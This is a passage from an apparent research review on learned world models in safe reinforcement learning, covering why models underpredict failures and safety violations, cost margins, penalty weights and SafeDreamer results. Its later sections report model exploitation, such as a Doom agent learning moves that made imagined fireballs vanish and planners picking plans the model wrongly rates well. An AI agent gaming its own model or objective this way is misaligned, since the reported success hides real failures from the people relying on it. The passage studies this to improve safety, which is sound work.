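Xu and colleagues tested the coverage explanation directly with a procedure called CureWM. They continued training the released model on its original 2,000 recordings plus 822 altered sequences (242 failures and 580 successes), without changing the network or the training objective. They trained a comparison model for the same number of steps on the original recordings alone.

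On the LIBERO-Goal test, AUROC was 0.495 for the comparison model and 0.743 for the model with the added sequences. Optimism was 79.5 per cent without the added sequences and 30.2 per cent with them, but the share of successful sequences wrongly rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. Three more training runs gave optimism between 37.6 and 43 per cent, so the main result is the best of four. The improvement partly extended to two groups of tasks that had supplied no altered sequences, with AUROC rising from 0.522 to 0.629 in one and from 0.466 to 0.587 in the other. On LIBERO-10, AUROC remained at chance level.

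The model had already trained on 300 policy failures in the original recordings. To see which failures help, Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 new policy failures with training on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed. Both training sets had the same number of failures per task and the same successful sequences.

| Added failures | Value of successful actions | Value of failing actions | Difference | Optimism |
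|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| Failures by the policy | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The policy failures mostly lowered the model's value estimates for all actions, whereas the altered demonstrations lowered the estimates for failing actions and left those for successful actions almost unchanged.

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose the training data show only one action in each situation. A model can then fit every outcome by looking at the situation and ignoring the action. Now add a second action that fails from the same starting point. A model that ignores actions must give both the same score u, where a higher u means a higher predicted probability of success. With the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, its total loss on the pair is

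ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + ln(1 + eᵘ).

If the model ignores the action, the smallest possible loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, at u = 0, where the predicted probability is one half. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. Training on such pairs therefore encourages the model to learn what the action changes. This argument uses a simplified loss and does not prove that the real network had been ignoring actions, but the values of 0.603 and 0.601 are what one would expect if it had.

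The comparison favours the altered demonstrations in one respect, because the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of training, the results were uneven. On one set of sequences, optimism about premature release fell from 52 to 23 per cent even though the model had seen no altered examples of it, but optimism about wrist tilt rose from 58 to 70 per cent. The researchers do not conclude that policy failures are useless in general.

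Xu and colleagues also created 822 extra records by resampling the 300 existing failures, but optimism remained at 78.3 per cent. New combinations of situation and action seem to have mattered more than giving more weight to old ones. This is only weak evidence against the averaging explanation, because the sampling procedure does not guarantee that the model trained on each record in proportion to its number of copies.

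Most test sequences, including 431 of the 484 failures, started from demonstrations that were also in the official training data. The released model's optimism was about 86 per cent on those 431 failures, compared with 26 per cent on the other 53. The model may have learned that certain familiar scenes end well. However, the 53 failures came from only three demonstrations, which may have differed in other ways.

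The added data sometimes improved the predicted values much more than the predicted images. Among 49 failures caused by a tilted wrist, the share with optimistic values fell from 93.9 to 24.5 per cent, while the share with optimistic images fell only from 100 to 81.6 per cent. In many of these cases, the model assigned a low value but still generated images that resembled success. Training a safe agent with a learned cost could similarly correct the cost without correcting the dynamics error.

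Xu and colleagues repeated the repair with another video model, Ctrl-World, on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. After training on successful demonstrations, the model's predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences ended closer to the image of a success than to that of the failure. With altered sequences added to the training data, the number was 10. The automatic measure probably exaggerated the problem. Three volunteers watched the predictions for 15 of the failures, and a majority saw a success in 8 cases before the repair and none after it, while the automatic measure counted 13 before and 6 after. The repaired model was also trained on 145 recordings and the comparison model on only 31, so both the variety and the amount of training data changed.

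### Hazards that the camera cannot show

A model may also fail to predict danger because the robot's sensors do not detect it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this with real safety constraints on a robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. In the other, it tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling any.

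In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues trained two latent safety filters, one using a colour camera and the other using both colour and infrared cameras. Over 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85 per cent of trials. The colour-only filter tended to intervene earlier, but its fallback action was wrong. In one recorded case, its model predicted that lifting the pan would itself lead to overheating. Overly pessimistic predictions about a recovery action, like overly optimistic ones, can therefore leave a robot in danger.

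With the bottle, the colour-only model made the more familiar error of underestimating the risk of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with an added touch sensor, which could help it tell a full bottle from an empty one, made this mistake only once. The colour-only model could recognise rice on the plate, but its images did not show beforehand whether the bottle held any, and more recordings of spills would not have changed that.

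Kim and colleagues also tested predictions 16 steps ahead on recorded data, and their figures allow a direct comparison between safe and unsafe outcomes.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe | Safe outcomes predicted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour only | 18% | 17% |
| Wax, colour and infrared | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rice, colour only | 6% | 0.4% |
| Rice, colour and touch | 6% | below 0.1% |

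Three of the four models misjudged unsafe outcomes far more often than safe ones. The fourth was about equally bad at both. This is some of the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the failures were violations of a safety constraint. Unsafe outcomes made up only about 10 per cent of outcomes in the wax task and 25 per cent in the rice task, so overall accuracy gives them little weight. The figures combine errors in the predicted state with errors of the failure classifier.

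The colour-only rice model missed 6 per cent of unsafe outcomes here, but more than half of the spills in the robot trials. Many of the recorded outcomes probably followed a spill that was already visible, which would make them easy to predict. The robot trials tested predictions from just before the spill, when a warning would still have been useful. Even an average over unsafe states can therefore hide poor predictions as danger begins.

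Kim and colleagues partly fixed both problems. They trained another wax model to predict infrared images from colour images alone, so that the robot needed no infrared camera at run time. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it still did not time its actions precisely and often intervened early. For the rice, they used the 50 recorded spills to choose a stricter threshold, so that the colour-only controller rejected any action sequence with a predicted spill probability of 0.02 or more. With a full bottle, it spilled in 14 per cent of trials, the same rate as the controller with touch. But with an empty bottle, it allowed the pouring motion in only 18 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for the controller with touch.

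### Models that predicted failures correctly

Some studies find that models overlook failures, but *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a robot policy inside a video model, reports that the model predicts both successes and failures reliably in most cases. The real-robot task was to fit a square piece over a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. The model correctly predicted that a misaligned piece would not go on. In the one missed failure the paper shows, the prediction was accurate until the final frame, where the real piece got stuck. The paper calls such misses "relatively rare" on its validation data but gives no count.

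The training data may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues first trained the model on large collections of mostly successful recordings, then on 128 attempts by the policy it was meant to simulate. That policy succeeded in 53 per cent of test trials, so its attempts probably included dozens of failures. Without this second step, the researchers say, the model's simulated failures were "brittle and unfaithful". Training the policy inside the adapted model raised its real success rate to 70 per cent over 30 trials, which would have been unlikely if the model had predicted that most bad actions would succeed. The result fits the coverage explanation well and counts against the idea that contact makes failures unpredictable regardless of the training data.

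Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) report failures in *GreenWAM* that are harder to explain this way. Their model generates a robot's next actions together with a video of the expected result. They adapted it to simulated two-armed tasks with 50 demonstrations per task, all in tidy scenes with a fixed appearance, and then reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in such scenes. In 19 of them, the model correctly predicted the outcome, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order or an object dropped beside its target, but still produced the actions that led to it. In Wang and colleagues' terms, these were bad choices rather than wrong predictions, so better predictions alone would not have prevented them.

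However, when the researchers changed the background, lighting, table height and clutter, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene or mispredicting what would happen in it. Success also depended much more on the accuracy of the predicted images. The success rate was 85 per cent in the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27 per cent in those with the least accurate. In the familiar scenes, it was between 86 and 96 per cent for all but the 6 per cent of episodes with the largest errors.

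Failure can make later images in an episode harder to predict, so Sidorov and colleagues also examined the first 100 steps alone. In the changed scenes, episodes with accurate early predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones.

The 19 correct predictions contradict Xu and colleagues' results less directly than they seem to. *GreenWAM*'s model predicted only a short sequence at a time and started each prediction from a fresh camera image, so it never had to predict a whole failure from the beginning. It also predicted the effects of actions it had generated itself. Xu and colleagues tested altered actions, and the model could predict correctly only if it accounted for the alteration. A planner that compares many candidate plans needs a model that can do this, since most of its candidates are actions that no policy would have chosen.

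### No map of error around a hazard

No published study appears to sort a constrained agent's prediction errors by distance from the nearest hazard. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close. It maps the output of a learned cost model across a C-shaped maze with a simulated robot. The model identifies only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states after 30,000 steps of initial training, and needs about 500,000 steps to become competent. For the dynamics, the paper gives only an average loss on data from random exploration, so the map shows where the agent fails to recognise a hazard but not where it mispredicts its own motion. The cost gap measured for CA-MAMBA, another constrained agent, does not locate the errors either, because it is a total over many steps.

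The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make in a simulator such as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which tracks the exact positions of the robot and every hazard. Researchers could group one-step prediction errors by distance from the nearest hazard and count the training examples in each group. In the Goal task, hazards do not affect the robot's motion, so any rise in dynamics error near them would point to a lack of data. With pillars, the same comparison could show how much error remains at the moment of contact even when examples are plentiful.

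## How can an agent do its task well and still mispredict violations?

A model can predict an agent's return accurately and its violations badly, because the two depend on different predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a wheeled robot will earn a return of 10.0 and commit 0.02 violations per episode, well within the designers' limit of 0.05. In the real environment, the robot earns 9.9 and commits 0.10 violations. The predicted return is off by about 1 per cent, but the robot commits five times as many violations as predicted and exceeds the limit.

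A single mistake could cause both errors. Suppose the violations are collisions with a pillar. The robot hits the pillar in 10 episodes out of 100, but the model predicted 2. If each collision delays the robot enough to reduce its return by 1.25, the eight unpredicted collisions lower the average return by 0.08 × 1.25 = 0.1. The two errors are almost the same size, but 0.1 is small compared with a return of 10, while 0.08 is more than the violation limit. An engineer who tested the model only by comparing predicted and realised returns would find almost nothing wrong. Even if each collision ended the episode and halved the return, the predicted return would be too high by only 0.4, or about 4 per cent.

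### One error, two consequences

Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, published in 2002, relates a model's errors at single steps to its error in the total. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) adapts it to tasks with costs. At each step, the model's error about return and its error about cost are

return: (r − r̂) + Σ ( p(s′) − p̂(s′) ) V̂ʳ(s′)

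cost: (c − ĉ) + Σ ( p(s′) − p̂(s′) ) V̂ᶜ(s′)

Hats again mark predictions, the sums run over all possible next states s′, and p is the probability of reaching each one. V̂ʳ and V̂ᶜ are the return and cost that the model predicts from s′ onwards. If we add up these errors along the paths the real system takes and average over many runs, we get exactly the difference between the realised and the predicted total.

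The transition error, p − p̂, is the same in both lines. It affects the predicted return only if the next states that the model confuses differ in future return, and the predicted cost only if they differ in future cost. On open floor, a mistake about how far the robot has rolled changes its predicted arrival time but not its predicted cost. Beside a pillar, confusing a near miss with a light touch may change the predicted return only slightly, because the touch causes a short delay, but change the predicted cost by a whole violation.

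A sufficiently accurate model avoids the problem. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) proves that such a model gives nearly correct estimates of both totals, but the required accuracy is hard to achieve in practice.

### Errors that task planning can tolerate

A planner with no constraint can succeed with a model that is wrong about most plans. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, worked out how wrong it can be. Their planner compares several action sequences and picks the one with the smallest predicted distance from the goal at the end. Let g₁ be the true final distance of the best sequence and gᵢ that of another one. The planner's choice is within ε of the best if

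|g₁ − ĝ₁| < ε

and, for every sequence that is worse than the best by more than ε,

|gᵢ − ĝᵢ| < (gᵢ − g₁) − ε.

The worse a sequence is, the larger its prediction error can be. Suppose the best sequence ends 0.1 metres from the goal, another ends 0.9 metres away, and ε is 0.1. The prediction for the best sequence must be correct to within 0.1 metres, but the other can be off by almost 0.7 metres.

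Nair and colleagues tested how prediction errors affect planning in a simple navigation task. The planner chose among 100 action sequences using the exact dynamics, and the researchers added noise to the predictions for one tenth of the sequences at a time. Noise on the best tenth sharply reduced the success rate over 500 trials, but noise on the worst tenth had almost no effect unless it was very large.

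They then trained a model, GAP, to predict what matters for the task. It receives an image of the goal and predicts how future images will differ from that image, so it does not have to model objects that do not need to move. They compared it with other models on 1,000 random action sequences for a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks. GAP had the highest average error but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences. It also raised the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of four tasks. In one example, the arm hit blocks that were not part of the task, and GAP did not predict that they would move.

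If one of those blocks were a glass, GAP would not predict that the arm was about to break it. Penalizing breakages in the planner's objective would not help. Suppose a safe route takes 10 seconds, and a shortcut takes 8 but ends in a collision with a penalty of 100. The shortcut's true total is 108, so the planner will choose correctly as long as the model underestimates that total by less than 98. A model that misses the collision underestimates it by 100, so the planner takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises the tolerable error to 998 and the actual error to 1,000, so the planner still takes the shortcut.

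Predicting violations also requires estimating the size of the cost, because a cost limit is an absolute number. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes this point about critics, networks that estimate the total future reward or cost of an action. Errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order. But if two plans have true costs of 4 and 6 and a cost critic estimates 2 and 3, the order is right, yet the second plan wrongly appears to meet a limit of 5.

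### What the cost gap consists of

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) applies the simulation lemma to a working agent and measures the result. Its method, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents inside a learned model that predicts both reward and cost. In one set of tests, the agents are soldiers and other units in battles in the video game StarCraft, and the cost is the number of units the team loses. In another, the agents share control of one simulated robot's joints, and the robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. The policy trains on imagined rollouts with 14 steps of predicted cost.

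For a given policy, the cost gap over those 14 steps is exactly

J − Ĵ = Σₜ γᵗ ( B_c(t) + γ B_V(t) ).

J is the realised cost, Ĵ the imagined cost, and γ the discount factor. Both terms in the brackets are averages over the real system's states and actions at step t.

B_c is the error in the predicted cost of the current step. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 on 10 per cent of its visits to a place, and no cost on the rest, the average cost there is 0.1. A model that predicts an average of 0.07 has an error of 0.03.

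B_V is the model's error in predicting the next state, measured by how much it changes the predicted future cost. Suppose the robot skids 30 per cent of the time when it crosses a wet patch, but the model predicts 10 per cent. If the model predicts a future cost of 2 after a skid and 0 otherwise, B_V is (0.3 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.4.

The formula follows from letting the robot drive some real steps and having the model predict the rest. With no real steps, the total is the imagined cost, and with 14 it is the realised cost. Each extra real step replaces one predicted cost and one predicted next state with real ones. B_c and B_V measure these two changes, which add up over the 14 steps to the whole gap between the imagined and realised costs.

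The future cost in B_V is the model's own prediction, so an error can appear in the sum at a later step than the one where the model made it. If the model predicts that skids are harmless, predicting too few of them adds nothing to B_V at that step. The missing cost appears later, when the real robot has skidded and the model fails to predict the collision that follows. Errors can also cancel, so a model that overestimates the danger in one corridor and underestimates it in another may have no cost gap for a policy that uses both.

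### A safety margin too large to use

A designer could try to allow for the gap by keeping the imagined cost some distance below the limit. To calculate a safe distance, Shmueli and Shperberg assume a bound on each kind of error. Let ε_c be the largest average cost error at any step. Let ε_P be the largest average transition error, measured as total variation, which is the greatest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any one event. With 14 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is at most

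13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P,

where c_max is the range of possible costs in one step.

The transition error has a much larger coefficient because a wrong next state can affect the cost of every later step. Without discounting, its coefficient over H steps is H(H − 1)/2, while the other is H. Doubling the horizon from 14 to 28 steps therefore raises the transition coefficient from 91 to 378 and the other from 14 to 28. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same quadratic growth for errors in predicted return. A fast robot needs to look further ahead because of its stopping distance, which makes the margin much larger.

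The cost over 14 discounted steps can vary by at most 13.1 c_max. Once ε_P exceeds 13.1/83.2, or about 0.16, the bound is larger than any possible gap and therefore uninformative. It becomes impractical at much smaller errors. A cost limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps allows about 0.33 in a 14-step window. If each step costs 0 or 1, the transition error would have to stay below 0.004 for the margin to fit within that allowance, even with perfect cost predictions.

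Shmueli and Shperberg estimated a transition error of 0.66 per agent in a StarCraft battle and 0.73 for a simulated robot. These are upper estimates, and the true errors may be much smaller. The method compares the model's prediction with a state that the network computes after receiving the next observation, so even a perfect model would usually score above zero. But the estimates are too high to show that the error is below 0.16, let alone 0.004.

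A tighter bound would reduce the margin only a little. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original lemma overstates the effect of large errors and long horizons, and derives a tight bound, which the error actually reaches in the worst case. For small errors, the original lemma is already the best linear approximation. A much smaller margin would therefore require knowing more than the size of the errors, such as whether they make dangerous states look safe.

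### The measured gap

Because the margin didn't help, Shmueli and Shperberg measured the gap directly in 18 training runs. Three runs used StarCraft battles between two teams of eight soldiers. The other 15 used HalfCheetah, in which two agents control the joints of a simulated two-legged robot. For the last tenth of each run, they compared the imagined cost over 14 steps with the realised episode cost, scaled to 14 steps. The comparison is approximate because the scaling spreads each episode's cost evenly over its steps.

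The model predicted too little cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and in the other run the realised cost was close to zero. In the StarCraft battles, the imagined cost was 0.73 lost soldiers and the realised cost was 1.08, so the model underestimated the losses by a third. For HalfCheetah with a limit of 25 and CA-MAMBA's usual training, it underestimated the cost by 35 per cent on average, but the three runs ranged from 4 to 68 per cent.

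The StarCraft team won 95 per cent of these battles even though its model underestimated the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg report no similar comparison for reward, so their results do not show whether the model predicted return more accurately than cost.

In StarCraft, hardly any of the gap came from the output that predicts the cost of the current step. Its average error on recorded states was less than 1 per cent of the realised cost. The direction of the transition error was consistent with the gap. In all three runs, the next states that the model predicted had an estimated future cost 7 to 8 per cent lower than that of the real ones. In HalfCheetah, the two errors together account for only about 0.002 of a gap of 0.020. The researchers computed these errors on states from the agent's whole memory, which may differ from the states along its current path.

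The cost gap reflects only errors that change the predicted cost, so these measurements do not show that the model's errors are concentrated near unsafe states. If a model misplaced a robot by three centimetres everywhere, the error would affect the gap beside a pillar but not on open floor. The gap could then be large even though the model was no worse near the pillar than anywhere else.

The cost output's small error does not show that it can predict violations either. In the StarCraft battles, the team lost 0.083 soldiers per step on average. An output that predicted 0.083 at every step would have no average error, yet it would never indicate when a soldier was about to die. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they did not measure how often the output correctly predicts the steps with actual losses.

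Agents without a learned model underestimate cost too. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* found that the cost critics of two model-free algorithms gave estimates consistently below the average cost over 1,000 real episodes. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation in a third algorithm, which also did poorly at staying within its cost limits. These errors arise partly because training favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. Some of CA-MAMBA's gap may therefore have the same origin, rather than coming from a lack of data near unsafe states.

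### Setting the price from real cost

If the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, depends on imagined cost, the multiplier stops rising too early when the model underestimates cost. With a cost limit of 10 and a model that misses a third of the cost, the multiplier would settle when the imagined cost was 10 and the realised cost was 15.

CA-MAMBA updates the penalty weight on cost using the measured cost of each real episode. If the weight converges, the policy's expected real cost is within the limit, regardless of the model's average error. This doesn't cap how many individual episodes exceed the limit, and the agent has to incur the cost to measure it. On a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, the average cost rose to 83 after 800,000 steps, then fell to 17 after a million.

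Shmueli and Shperberg compared several ways of setting the penalty. Each result in the table comes from three runs. The limit in StarCraft was zero losses.

| Price on cost | StarCraft: soldiers lost | StarCraft: battles won | HalfCheetah: cost, limit 5 | HalfCheetah: cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 63% | 474 | 400 |
| Set from imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| Set from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 18.2 | 16.6 |
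| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 0.6 and 2.4 | 2.7 and 1.2 |

The last row gives two HalfCheetah figures because the researchers repeated that test.

In StarCraft, measured cost led to slightly fewer losses than imagined cost at the same win rate, but the results overlap, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.43. The penalty weight rose further with measured cost, to 0.54 compared with 0.22. This would be expected if the model underestimates cost, but the two signals also have different scales because the measured one is the total for a whole episode, while the imagined one is a discounted prediction.

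The HalfCheetah results are mixed. With a cost limit of 25, the average cost was within the limit when the penalty weight was adjusted using measured cost and far above it when the weight was adjusted using imagined cost, though the imagined-cost runs varied widely and one of the three met the limit. With a limit of 5, both averages were too high, but two of the three imagined-cost runs met the limit, compared with one of the measured-cost runs. The theoretical argument for using measured cost is strong, but these experiments are too small to show how much it helps.

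Fixing the weight on cost at 1, equal to the weight on reward, produced the lowest costs. The model's cost predictions were therefore good enough to guide the team towards safer actions, even though their total was too low. CA-MAMBA rescales the predicted costs in each training batch so that only their relative sizes matter. If every prediction were a third too low, the policy would learn the same behaviour. The main problem with the learned weight was that it rose too slowly.

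A very high penalty can also fail. At a penalty of 5, the StarCraft team avoided fighting, won no battles and recorded the maximum of 8 lost soldiers, because surviving soldiers count as lost if enemies remain at the end.

A planner can also use relative costs. SPOWL, an agent built by Latyshev and colleagues, accepts a plan only if the plan's predicted cost is no higher than the average for action sequences from the agent's trained policy. If the model underestimates all of these costs by the same factor, the comparison is still correct. But the test only shows that a plan is as safe as the policy, and it fails if the model underestimates one plan's cost much more than the others.

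### When no price helps

Measured cost cannot correct the policy if the model predicts the same cost for safe and unsafe actions. Shmueli and Shperberg illustrate this with a choice between two actions and a limit of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model predicts both rewards correctly but has no data on the violation, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both. At a price λ, the predicted values are

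safe: 0 − λ × 0 = 0

unsafe: 1 − λ × 0 = 1.

The agent chooses the unsafe action and incurs a cost of 1, so the penalty weight rises. The predicted values stay the same, so the agent repeats the choice and the weight keeps rising without limit. The measured cost shows that something is wrong, but the policy learns from the model's predictions, which give it no reason to prefer the other action.

The example assumes the model never learns from the violations. CA-MAMBA retrains its model on the episodes it records, which would normally correct such an obvious mistake. The mistake could persist if the sensors cannot distinguish the two situations, as with Kim and colleagues' opaque bottle, or if violations are so rare that they barely affect the training loss.

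The policy can also be wrong when the agent measures its total cost correctly but the model underestimates cost in narrow passages only. Those passages then seem safer, relative to the open floor, than they are. A larger penalty on cost would discourage the robot from using them but would also make it too cautious everywhere else.

### Near-zero cost in the training environment

Despite these problems, model-based agents can meet strict limits in the environment they trained in. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds cost predictions to the DreamerV3 algorithm. One version plans 15 steps ahead and estimates each plan's cost over a full episode by multiplying its average predicted cost per step by the episode length. If enough plans stay below the limit, it selects those with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it selects those with the lowest predicted cost. Another version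 trains a policy on trajectories simulated by the learned model.

On five camera-based tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, the version of SafeDreamer with the trained policy incurred 94.3 per cent less cost than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent, at a similar return. SafeDreamer was also compared with the original DreamerV3, which ignores cost, on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, every step in which a wheel skids has a cost of 1. SafeDreamer's average cost was 0.04 and DreamerV3's was 580, while SafeDreamer's return was less than 2 per cent lower. In FormulaOne, where the car has to avoid barriers and fences, SafeDreamer's cost was 0.43 and DreamerV3's was 56, but SafeDreamer's return was 21 per cent lower.

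SafeDreamer kept costs low in both racing tasks while setting its penalty weight from imagined cost, so that method can work when the model is good enough. The low costs also limit how far the model can have underestimated the final policy's cost. If the realised cost is 0.04 and the imagined cost is not negative, the underestimate is at most 0.04. But we can learn little about how well the model predicts skids from a policy that rarely skids. The policy may succeed by staying in states that the model predicts well.

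Prediction errors still affected the design. In the camera-based tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2.0 instead of 0 because the learned cost outputs can be slightly positive even in completely safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might have found no acceptable plan. They also found that how much SafeDreamer reduced cost depended strongly on the size of the latent state and on how the model learned to reconstruct its observations. They take this as a sign that accurate predictions of safety-related states matter, though they measured the change in cost and not the accuracy of those predictions.

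SafeDreamer learned each task separately and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, incurred substantial costs while doing so. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2 for collisions and leaving the road. The other vehicles started in new positions each time, but SafeDreamer had already trained on the same road for four million steps.

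## Does planning seek out the model's errors?

Planning can turn a model's rare errors into frequent violations because a planner chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome, not a random one. A prediction may be favourable because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. Choosing a plan because of a favourable error is called model exploitation. A planner can exploit errors without detecting them, by ranking plans by predicted outcome. Experiments show that exploitation happens, sometimes severely, but not with every planner. Some failures that look like exploitation have other causes.

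### A rare error, chosen every time

Suppose a robot compares 1,000 candidate routes to a goal, and the 100 fastest cut through a hazard while the other 900 are safe. The model rates every safe route correctly but misses 5 per cent of the unsafe ones, so 905 routes pass the safety check, including 5 unsafe ones. If the robot picked one of the 905 at random, it would enter a hazard 0.55 per cent of the time. But it picks the fastest, so it always enters a hazard, because the 5 unsafe routes are faster than all the safe ones.

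This result depends on the assumption that unsafe routes are faster. The table shows the result under different versions of this assumption, with the five misses falling at random among the 100 unsafe routes.

| Speed of the 100 unsafe routes | Chance that the chosen route is unsafe |
|---|---|
| All slower than the fastest safe route | 0% |
| Same spread of speeds as the safe routes | 0.55% |
| 1 faster than every safe route, 99 with the same spread | 5.5% |
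| 10 faster than every safe route, 90 with the same spread | 42% |
| All faster than every safe route | 100% |

The 42 per cent is almost entirely the chance that at least one of the ten shortcuts is among the five misses. Safety tasks tend to resemble the lower rows, because a cost limit matters only when unsafe behaviour earns more return. In Ji and colleagues' test with the Car robot, the algorithm that ignored cost earned about three quarters more return than the best one that stayed within the limit.

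A larger search makes the problem worse. Suppose that a tenth of the candidate routes are unsafe, that these are the fastest, and that the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that each unsafe route is safe. The robot then chooses an unsafe route 5 per cent of the time with 10 candidates, 40 per cent of the time with 100, and more than 99 per cent of the time with 1,000.

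The effect is weaker in practice because a model's errors are rarely independent. If all the unsafe routes cross the same hazard, the model may classify all of them as unsafe or none. If it misses the hazard 5 per cent of the time, the robot enters the hazard 5 per cent of the time, however many routes it compares.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a general formula for planners that minimise the predicted distance to a goal. The predicted distance for a plan a is

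D̂(a) = D(a) + ε(a),

where D is the real distance and ε the model's error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the N candidates are about equally good in reality, the chosen plan looks better than it is by roughly

σ √(2 ln N).

With σ at 1 centimetre, this gives 2.1 centimetres for 10 candidates and 3.7 for 1,000, compared with exact averages of 1.5 and 3.2. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the size of the errors, so a better model helps more than a smaller search. An error that all candidates share doesn't affect the choice, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, but most planners draw new ones close to the previous best, so the search may increasingly concentrate in a region that the model overrates.

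### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what such a planner does when it searches for longer. They ran the cross-entropy method, a common planner, for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences. It ranks the sequences by how close the model's predicted final states are to a goal image. After every round, they ran the current plan in the simulator.

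The Wall task requires moving through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate dropped from 56 per cent after 11 rounds to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the failed final plan with the earlier successful one, the failed plan scored better under the model.

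The effect varied widely across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved along the way. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two of those lost none. None of the tasks has a cost limit, so the study shows that planners exploit models but not how often this causes a violation.

On Wall, the position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the search's failing plans exploited this mismatch. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached a success rate of 82 per cent.

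Some failing plans used actions outside the range of the training data. Restricting the planner to that range cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 per cent on Wall but left it at 16 per cent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. On Cube, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues got better results with a small network trained to infer the actions from two consecutive states. They applied it to the predicted states and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 per cent without changing the world model.

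### The monsters that stopped firing

In an early example of exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. They trained a model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained the agent only inside that model.

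In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the model's internal state as well as its predicted images, which gave it more ways to steer the model into errors.

Adding randomness to the model's predictions made its errors harder to exploit. A temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. The table gives average scores at each temperature.

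| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions score 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores inside the model did no better than chance outside it. At 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the model because the model had become harder than the real game. Above that, the model was too unpredictable for the agent to learn as much. Scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 for the best result in the real game.

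The failure at temperature 0.10 was mostly ordinary model error rather than exploitation. The imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any behaviour would have scored close to 2,100. The agent did not need to seek out the error, and it could learn nothing about fireballs. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the error depended on how the agent moved and training favoured the movements that caused it.

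### The same bias without a dynamics model

Selection also helps explain why the cost critics of two model-free algorithms underestimated cost in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates gives a result that is too low on average:

E[ minₐ ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ] ≤ minₐ Q(a).

Q(a) is the true future cost of action a, and ε(a) is an error that averages zero. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is 8 in all but one case in 1,024.

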